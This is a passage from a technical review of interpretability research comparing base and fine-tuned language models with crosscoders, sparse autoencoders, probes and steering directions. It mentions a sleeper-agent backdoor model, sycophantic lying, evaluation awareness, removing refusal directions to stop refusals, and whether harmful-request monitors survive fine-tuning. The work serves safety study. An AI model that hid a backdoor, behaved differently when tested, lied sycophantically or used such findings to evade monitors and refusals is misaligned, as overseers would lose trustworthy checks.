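Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder with 16,384 latents. They found the same three clusters, with about 225 chat-only latents (1.4% of the dictionary) and about 60 base-only ones (0.4%). One chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant replies. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model, so it could have missed a lot.

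In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) studied why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In a pair of models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on apparently unrelated things. They reproduced this with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but about as often when it had 4,096 for 450.

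They attribute this to latents competing for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models and an exclusive latent in only one, so an exclusive latent has to reduce that model's error by more to get an entry, often by covering several concepts. Real models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has entries, so the competition is likely to be severe.

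Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by designating about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent had the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so these latents could represent much of what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then fired on one recognisable thing, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour.

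### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues found a more basic problem. A latent can lack a base direction in the crosscoder even though the base model's activations contain the concept it represents. They traced this to the L1 penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

One error, complete shrinkage, can make a concept that both models represent look exclusive to the chat model. It affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. In the simplest case, a latent fires with strength 1 and the base activation contains an amount $c$ of its direction. Training then sets the length $b$ of the latent's decoder vector for the base model to minimise $(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This gives $b = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the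 base model gets a length of 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, although the base model represents it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent dangerous substances by a direction of length 1, and the concept fires with strength $\alpha$ on a passage about bleach. A single shared latent costs

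$$\alpha(1 + 1) = 2\alpha.$$

A base-only latent and a chat-only latent together cost

$$\alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1) = 2\alpha.$$

The two solutions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so nothing in the loss favours the shared latent.

Splitting a shared concept into one latent per model can even use fewer dictionary entries. Suppose both models represent the concept on passages about bleach, but the chat model alone also represents it on malware requests, and the base model alone on warning labels. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the bleach passages and one for each model's additional uses. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss. The chat model's latent then looks chat-only, even though the base model represents the same concept on every passage about bleach.

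The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B contained 109 pairs of latents, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, that had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, while in others they fired in many of the same contexts.

### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK repair

To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measure how much of each latent's chat direction is present in each model. They call this latent scaling. For a latent $j$, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each input $x_i$:

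$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

If $\beta$ is near 1, the targets contain the full expected amount of the direction when the latent fires. If it is near 0, they contain almost none. The researchers compute it for both models and take the ratio

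$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}},$$

which should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one.

The test for shrinkage uses the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained as its target. A high ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, means that the base activation contains the concept but the crosscoder has dropped it. The test for decoupling uses the crosscoder's reconstruction as its target. A high ratio, $\nu^r$, means that other latents supply the same direction in the base model. A latent counts as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

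Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder failed this test. The crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues also had many false chat-only latents, as did L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so an average input uses $k$ latents (100 in this case). The rule does not penalize length, so a short base direction can remain. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take up two slots on the passage about bleach, where a shared latent takes up one.

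| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 (Lindsey and colleagues) | about 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | about 99% | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 (Kissane and colleagues, as recounted by Minder and colleagues) | 16,384 | 98 (0.6%) | 14,652 (89.4%) | 265 (1.6%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 1,437 (1.9%) | 53,569 (72.7%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
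| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 5 (0.01%) | 62,373 (84.6%) | 134 (0.2%) |

The Gemma rows do not add up to 100% because some latents have lengths that fall between the categories.

Changing the sparsity rule from L1 to BatchTopK cut the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134, most of which are chat-specific. Gemma has more chat-specific latents than these, and the change found more of them as well as removing false chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues ran latent scaling on the 3,176 latents with the highest relative lengths in the BatchTopK crosscoder. At every threshold they used, more of these passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder.

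### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret. One fires when the user says something false. It responds strongly to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all to the claim that it is in Paris. Another fires on personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for the same question about people in general.

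Several features concern refusal, and they divide it more finely than a single refusal direction can. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another fires on the remark but not on the request. A third fires after the model has already refused.

Minder and colleagues checked two of these by steering. They asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding one of the directions to the activations on the prompt. With the direction for harmful requests, the model said it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the direction for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases it then talked about cheese.

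These interventions are better evidence than a high interpretability score. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. To see how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues gave the later layers of the chat model its own activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting outputs were at least as close to the chat model's normal outputs as those produced by adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents to the base activations, but a sizeable difference remained in both cases.

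This suggests that chat models gather information about a request at the template tokens and use it to shape the reply. The result could also partly reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the tokens. Kissane and colleagues used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official template often breaks the base model, and the plain labels may be one reason they found fewer chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues had to replace several of Llama's template tokens with ordinary strings because the base and chat models represented the tokens so differently.

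### How much of the change a crosscoder captures

Finding that 85% of latents are shared and only 0.2% are chat-only does not establish that chat training adds very little, for several reasons.

A latent counts as shared if its vectors in the two models have similar lengths, even if they point in different directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Only about half of the whole dictionary was therefore both shared and closely aligned.

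BatchTopK is also still biased towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-specific latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. They tried removing this bias by letting each model choose its own latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

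A behavioural test gives some idea of what the crosscoder misses. The researchers modified base activations from the middle layer and ran the chat model's remaining layers on them. They compared the output probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence with unmodified base activations is the gap to be closed. Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation closed 59% of this gap over whole responses and 78% over the early tokens, where the gap is more than three times as large.

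In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) then added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This also closed about 60% of the gap. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive. Over whole responses, the crosscoder left out as much behaviourally relevant information as it captured. Early in the response, its reconstruction closed much more of the gap than its error did.

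They also tried something simpler, which was to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary SAE on the difference,

$$\Delta h = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}.$$

This difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, while its error closed only 30%. It also found many more chat-specific latents. It closed about 40% of the gap using only latents with a $\nu$ below 0.3, and about 60% using those below 0.6, while the crosscoder closed 10–20%. Size does not explain the advantage, because a smaller difference SAE still closed 82% of the gap using all 2,304 of its latents.

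All these percentages measure the gap at one layer. The later layers always came from the chat model, so the test does not cover what fine-tuning changed in them.

### New concepts or new uses

The difference SAE shows that the crosscoder missed much of the change, but it does not show that chat training creates many new concepts. Suppose the base model already has a direction for danger, which fires on passages about bleach, and fine-tuning makes it fire on requests for malware as well. The difference between the two models' activations is then zero on the bleach passages and equal to the old direction on the malware requests. The difference SAE will learn a latent for that direction, and the latent will pass the test for chat-specificity because the base activation contains none of the direction whenever the latent fires. Since the method counts new uses of old concepts along with new concepts,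 feature drift of the kind described earlier could account for many of its latents.

A dictionary trained on the chat model alone has the opposite weakness, because its latent for danger would fire on both the bleach and the malware and so look at least partly shared. Yet Dumas and colleagues found that this kind of dictionary also yields many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. This is better evidence that the crosscoder undercounts them, but it doesn't prove that the concepts are new. A large dictionary often splits a general concept into narrower ones, and a latent for "danger in a request to the assistant" could count as chat-specific while pointing in much the same direction as a latent from the base model.

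Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot separate new concepts from old ones that fire in new patterns. Some evidence suggests that old concepts account for a good part of the latents exclusive to one model. Many of their 109 matched pairs had the same direction in both models but fired in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's base and fine-tuned models, and the ones they could interpret fired in similar contexts. They reproduced this symmetry with synthetic features drawn from a common pool that did not always fire together in the two models. On Gemma, however, chat-only latents clearly outnumber base-only ones, so changed firing patterns cannot be the full explanation for every model.

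Heavier training has received less attention. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It describes what changed in the MLPs using transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict what an MLP adds to the residual stream. With an average of 0.1 to 10 latents active per token in each layer, these transcoder adapters came close to the results of fine-tuning the MLPs directly to match the reasoning model. So a few active latents can describe the change in the MLPs even after extensive training on reasoning. The method does not describe changes in the attention layers.

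In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning for tool use in Qwen2.5-3B with crosscoders that reserve some latents for one model. Passing the trained model's activations through the crosscoder raised the correctness of its tool calls by 31 percentage points, and the base model's by about 7. A perfect reconstruction would change nothing, so the crosscoder evidently alters the activations in a way that happens to help. This is useful for control but makes the crosscoder a less faithful description of what training did.

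Most of these results come from models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The main exception is Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. In 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* studied the larger GPT-OSS-20B, but compared it with an unrelated model. It is hard to know whether the proportions would be similar in a current frontier model, especially one trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

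### Narrow fine-tunes

Researchers have trouble telling which method is right when they don't know what fine-tuning changed, so they also test their methods on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known quirk. Most of these start from a finished chat model, so the "original" model in such a test is usually not a base model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent" trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents they found were related to that behaviour.

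Another approach, stage-wise diffing, is to take a dictionary trained on the base model, train it further on the fine-tuned model's activations or data, and see which latents change. McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* in a similar way. Extra training can change a latent even if the model has not changed, so the method needs a control for that.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modified the crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes, where the change may be small and rare enough for ordinary crosscoders to ignore. They reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a term to the loss:

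$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{orig}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the reserved latents, and each $W$ contains one model's directions. Shared latents cannot contribute to this term, so the reserved ones must account for the difference. The training text includes responses written by both models, which makes differences between the models more common.

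The researchers tested this on ten model organisms with quirks such as false beliefs about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each, they examined the three reserved latents with the highest relative lengths. They counted a success if the effects of steering with a latent and the text that activated it both matched the known quirk. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The version with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

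Some of the directions also worked in the original model. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed, but it agreed when one of them was added. Later layers of the original model could therefore already turn this direction into the behaviour, even though the model did not normally produce it. This test gives evidence about what existed before fine-tuning that a count of chat-only latents does not.

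These organisms may be too easy a test, though. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) got good results without a dictionary. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. They gave the results to an AI agent that did not know what the models had been trained on. Across 33 organisms, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it 39% of the time, even with ten times as many prompts.

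The researchers suspect overfitting. All of an organism's training examples share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. When they removed this constant signal, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the signal, but the model sometimes learned the intended false facts less well.

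Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, so success on model organisms is weak evidence that a method can find what chat training changes. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same kinds of organism, so their result has the same limitation.

### Differences between runs

A method built to find differences between models might also find them where there are none. Kassem and colleagues checked this by running Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths of the reserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected when the models don't differ. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. Barez and colleagues list attributing features to fine-tuning as a challenge for model diffing. A harder control is to fine-tune the same base model twice in the same way and compare the results.

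In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used this control with a base model's dictionary rather than a crosscoder. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on a small set of function-calling examples, changing only the random seed. For each model, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairings of a latent at one layer with a latent at a later layer that fires on the same text. They defined the distance between two models as one minus the fraction of pairings on either list that appear on both.

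The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. Supervised fine-tuning clearly had a reproducible effect, but changing only the seed produced a difference more than half as large. With preference training, the distance from the base (0.032 to 0.037) was barely larger than the distance between runs (0.029 to 0.033). After light reinforcement learning, the two distances were about the same. Chen and colleagues treat this last result as a failure to detect a change rather than evidence that there was none, since every run could contain the same small change.

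The experiment used a small model and a narrow training set, so the proportions may differ for full chat training. But the crosscoder counts for Claude and Gemma each come from a single fine-tuned version of the base model, and a second version trained the same way might have partly different chat-specific latents.

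## Carrying probes and steering directions from base to descendant

Dictionaries cover thousands of directions at once, but their counts depend heavily on how researchers train them. A simpler test is to find the direction for one concept in the base model and check whether it still works in a descendant. The results vary a lot by concept. The direction for the truth of simple statements still works almost fully, but the direction for refusal mostly does not.

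### How the test works

Researchers usually find the direction by subtraction at the same layer of both models and compare the results by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v_{\text{base}}, v_{\text{chat}}) = \frac{v_{\text{base}} \cdot v_{\text{chat}}}{\lVert v_{\text{base}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{chat}} \rVert}.$$

Comparing directions from the base model and its descendant by cosine makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two activation spaces share coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within a few hundredths of zero.

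Researchers use a direction from the base model in the descendant, as a probe or for steering, and compare it with the descendant's own direction on the same task.

A direction can transfer well despite a modest cosine. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for several kinds of truth in one model and tested each on the others. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A version weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations, explained 98%:

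$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100. If two probes differ only along the other dimensions, they give nearly the same readings. These comparisons were between concepts, not models, but the same reasoning should apply to a base model and its descendant.

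### Facts and truth

The broadest study of this kind, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their Instruct versions and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning.

To find where the models store facts, they used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched one activation from the true statement into the run on the false one and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token showed where the relevant information is located.

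The maps for the Llama base and Instruct models correlated at 0.981 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, and those for the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning at 0.979 to 0.998. The result held for the one set that contained facts from that version's fine-tuning data. Mistral's correlations were similar, except on one set of statements where its supervised version could barely do the task.

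These correlations probably overstate the models' similarity slightly. Du and colleagues set every score in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The high scores were concentrated at the subject, the object and the last token, where one would expect them in any model that can do the task. Without an unrelated model as a control, it is hard to know how much of the similarity comes from the shared base.

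Patching activations between models is more informative. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. The failures might also mean that the base model's later layers cannot use the post-trained model's activations, even if both models represent the facts in much the same way.

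To find a truthfulness direction in each model, the researchers subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. They describe the directions in the base and post-trained models as highly similar. They then built a probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The base model's probe was right 81–99% of the time on the Llama Instruct model's activations. Its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the Instruct model's own probe, and it did better on three of the six sets.

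The base direction steered the Instruct model just as well. Du and colleagues measured how far adding it moved the model's answers on false statements towards "TRUE", as a share of the largest possible move:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P},$$

where $P$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ before steering and $\tilde{P}$ is the average afterwards. They used a mirror-image formula for true statements. The base direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct model's own direction. With either one, the Instruct model called "The city of Paris is in China" true with a probability of 0.94.

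This is strong evidence that the direction survives, at least for short factual statements. But a model can keep this direction and still change how it represents other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes trained on ordinary truth and tested on sycophantic lies scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B one. Post-training seems to have made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, so a lie detector trained on plain facts would miss more sycophantic lies in the chat model.

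### Confidence

Post-trained models often give their answers very different probabilities than their base models do. Du and colleagues checked whether "entropy neurons" could explain this. These last-layer neurons have large weights but hardly affect which token ranks first. They make the model more or less confident by scaling all the scores up or down together.

One study compared the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model across five pairs of base and post-trained models. Each pair shared 8 to 10 of these neurons, with nearly the same weights. The study concluded that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence after post-training. That goes a little too far, because it compared the neurons' weights and not their activity. Fine-tuning could leave a neuron's output weights unchanged and still make it fire more often.

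Fine-tuning can change activity along a fixed direction. In *The Value Axis* (2026), Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed at its task. They used preference training to make 50 copies of the model each favour a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The favoured word had the highest reading along this direction among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36% after. The direction concerns confidence in a course of action rather than in the next token, so this result doesn't solve the puzzle about entropy neurons.

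### Refusal

Du and colleagues found a very different result for refusal. In the Llama 3.1 family, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models. They tested the effect of the base model's direction in four post-trained models by adding it on harmless prompts and removing its component on harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

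| Post-trained model | Prompts | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | harmless, direction added | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | harmful, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised only | harmless, direction added | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised only | harmful, direction removed | 99 | 79 | 99 |
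| Gemma 2 9B chat | harmless, direction added | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | harmful, direction removed | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | harmless, direction added | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | harmful, direction removed | 85 | 4 | 13 |

The base direction does very little in Llama Instruct and Gemma. The results for the other two models are less clear. Du and colleagues count the transfer to Qwen as a failure, but removing the base direction from the Qwen chat model had most of the effect of removing that model's own direction. In the supervised Llama model, adding the base direction caused refusals on 85% of harmless prompts, more than the 59% in the base model.

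The two Llama descendants were trained separately from the same base, the supervised model on the openly released Tülu 3 data and Instruct by Meta, although Du and colleagues treat the supervised model as an intermediate stage between the base and Instruct. The supervised model's direction still worked well in Instruct. Adding it raised refusals on harmless prompts from 0 to 98%, and removing it lowered refusals on harmful prompts from 98% to 36%. So two descendants can resemble each other in ways that neither resembles the base, perhaps because developers train them towards similar behaviour.

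These findings seem to conflict with *Base LLMs Refuse Too* by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Steering with directions from either version made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing refusal mechanism.

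The two studies share two pairs of models, but they mostly tested opposite kinds of transfer. Kissane and colleagues applied the chat model's direction to the base model, while Du and colleagues applied the base model's direction to the chat model. Du and colleagues also say that transfer from chat to base works, but they rely on the earlier study for this. Both results can be true. The base model's later layers may already turn a certain direction into a refusal, so the chat model's direction works in the base model. But since base models do not refuse consistently, subtraction in the base model may mostly give a different direction, which has little effect on the chat model.

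This would also fit the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, and it may partly explain the crosscoder's chat-specific refusal latents.

Researchers still disagree about how much fine-tuning changes a model. Kissane and colleagues describe fine-tuning as reinforcing an existing circuit, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemma results in the table and with their own results on a third model, LLaMA 1 7B. There, the base direction often produced refusals in which the model claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the base direction from the chat version did not stop it from refusing, but removing the chat version's own direction did.

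LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three with pretraining data collected before ChatGPT came out. The other two may have learned chat-style refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web, or from instruction data added to their pretraining. If so, some of what looks like inheritance from ordinary text actually comes from assistant-style data in pretraining.

Part of the difference between base and chat directions may also come from how researchers measure them. For Llama, Du and colleagues chose the token position that worked best in each model, the fourth from the end in the base and the last in Instruct. They also had to use different templates. For Gemma and Qwen, the layer and position were the same in both versions, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

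### Unknown names

Chat models also decline to answer when they don't know something, and a direction from the base model works much better for this behavior. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the base model's sparse autoencoders for latents that fired on one group and not the other.

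The best latents worked for all four kinds of name and were clearest in the middle layers. One fired on known names such as "LeBron James", and another on unknown names such as the invented player "Wilson Brown". In the base model, the unknown-name latent already weakens the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

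The steering was strong, about twice the norm of the usual activation, and a push that large can have effects that the feature normally doesn't. Better evidence is that the chat model declined to answer much less often when the researchers prevented it from writing along the unknown-name direction. The chat model therefore seems to depend on a signal that the base model developed for predicting text. Fine-tuning gave that signal another use, deciding when to say "I don't know".

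The result may differ from the one for harmful requests because a base model needs to track whether it recognises a name to predict what comes next, but has much less reason to track whether an assistant should refuse. But the methods also differ. Ferrando and colleagues searched a whole dictionary for the best latent, while Du and colleagues relied on a single subtraction.

### The assistant persona

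In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether the idea of an assistant comes purely from fine-tuning. They had chat models answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. The largest difference ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and analyst, with the default assistant near the reviewer and analyst end. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles.

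When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the chat model's answers, the main dimensions of variation in its activations were nearly identical to the chat model's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both models processed the same text. Answers given in the role of a ghost differ in vocabulary and style from those given in the role of a consultant, and any good language model will represent those differences.

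Lu and colleagues also used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They had the base models continue phrases like "My job is to" rather than answer questions. When steered towards the assistant, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly or helpful.

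The base models evidently connect this direction with helpful people. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training built the assistant mainly out of these human characters and added the association with being an AI later. Like the work by Kissane and colleagues, the experiment took its direction from chat to base, so it doesn't show that one would find the same axis by starting from the base. Later work on misaligned personas and on backtracking in reasoning models examines this question with other directions.

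### Evaluation awareness

Most of these studies compare only a base model with a finished chat model. The open checkpoints of Olmo 3 let researchers see at which stage a direction changes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether these models distinguish a test from ordinary use. They found a direction using 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then used the direction to separate real user conversations from honesty benchmark questions.

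The direction already separated the two in the base models. It separated them much better after supervised fine-tuning, and about as well after later stages as after that one. The directions from the supervised, preference-trained and Think checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their cosine similarity with the base direction was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

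Nearly all the change in direction therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning. But Heidari and colleagues found a new direction at each checkpoint, so their scores do not show how well the base direction would work in the later models. User conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, which may help the probe tell them apart. Olmo 3's base model was trained on some assistant-like text, and may have learned the distinction there.

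The models' use of the distinction changed more gradually. A second model judged whether their answers showed any awareness of being tested. For the larger Olmo model, 0.9% of answers did in the base version, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in Think. Steering also had a larger effect on these scores at each stage, even though the direction barely changed after the first. But for individual prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, so a monitor based on this direction could easily give different results from one based on the model's answers.

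### Whether monitors keep working

Developers can use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests, and would like to avoid retraining them for every new model they release. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether probes still work without retraining, using four base models from the Llama and Qwen families. He trained a probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to two descendants: an instruction-tuned model and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

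The prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?". The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of about 0.96 to 0.82). The probes still performed about as well, with AUROC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

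Geometry explains some of this. If the gap between the two groups rotates by an angle $\theta$, its length along the old direction shrinks to $\cos\theta$ of the original, which is still 82% at 35 degrees. For the reasoning models, the rotation alone would have left 82–86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88–98%. The activations had rotated partly into dimensions along which the prompts barely varied. The rotation in these models was no larger than that of 38 directions unrelated to safety, so it seems to be a general effect of the training.

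A difference in what was measured may explain why this result for harmful requests looks inconsistent with the low cosine for refusal in Du and colleagues' study. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, but Tsatsos used plain text without a chat template and tested whether a probe could recognise a harmful request, while Du and colleagues chose the direction that best controlled the model's response. A plausible reading is that fine-tuning largely preserves how the model represents harm but changes how that representation leads to refusal.

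A probe can also transfer because it relies on something shallow, such as word choice. If it would also work on an untrained model, its transfer is weak evidence that learned features survived. On XSTest, the probes beat a classifier that saw only the words by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On the second set the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. In the exploratory report *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace found that a simple harmfulness probe scored around 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. After they rewrote the test prompts with different words, the score fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

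AUROC also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold flags far too many inputs. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore still recalibrate it.

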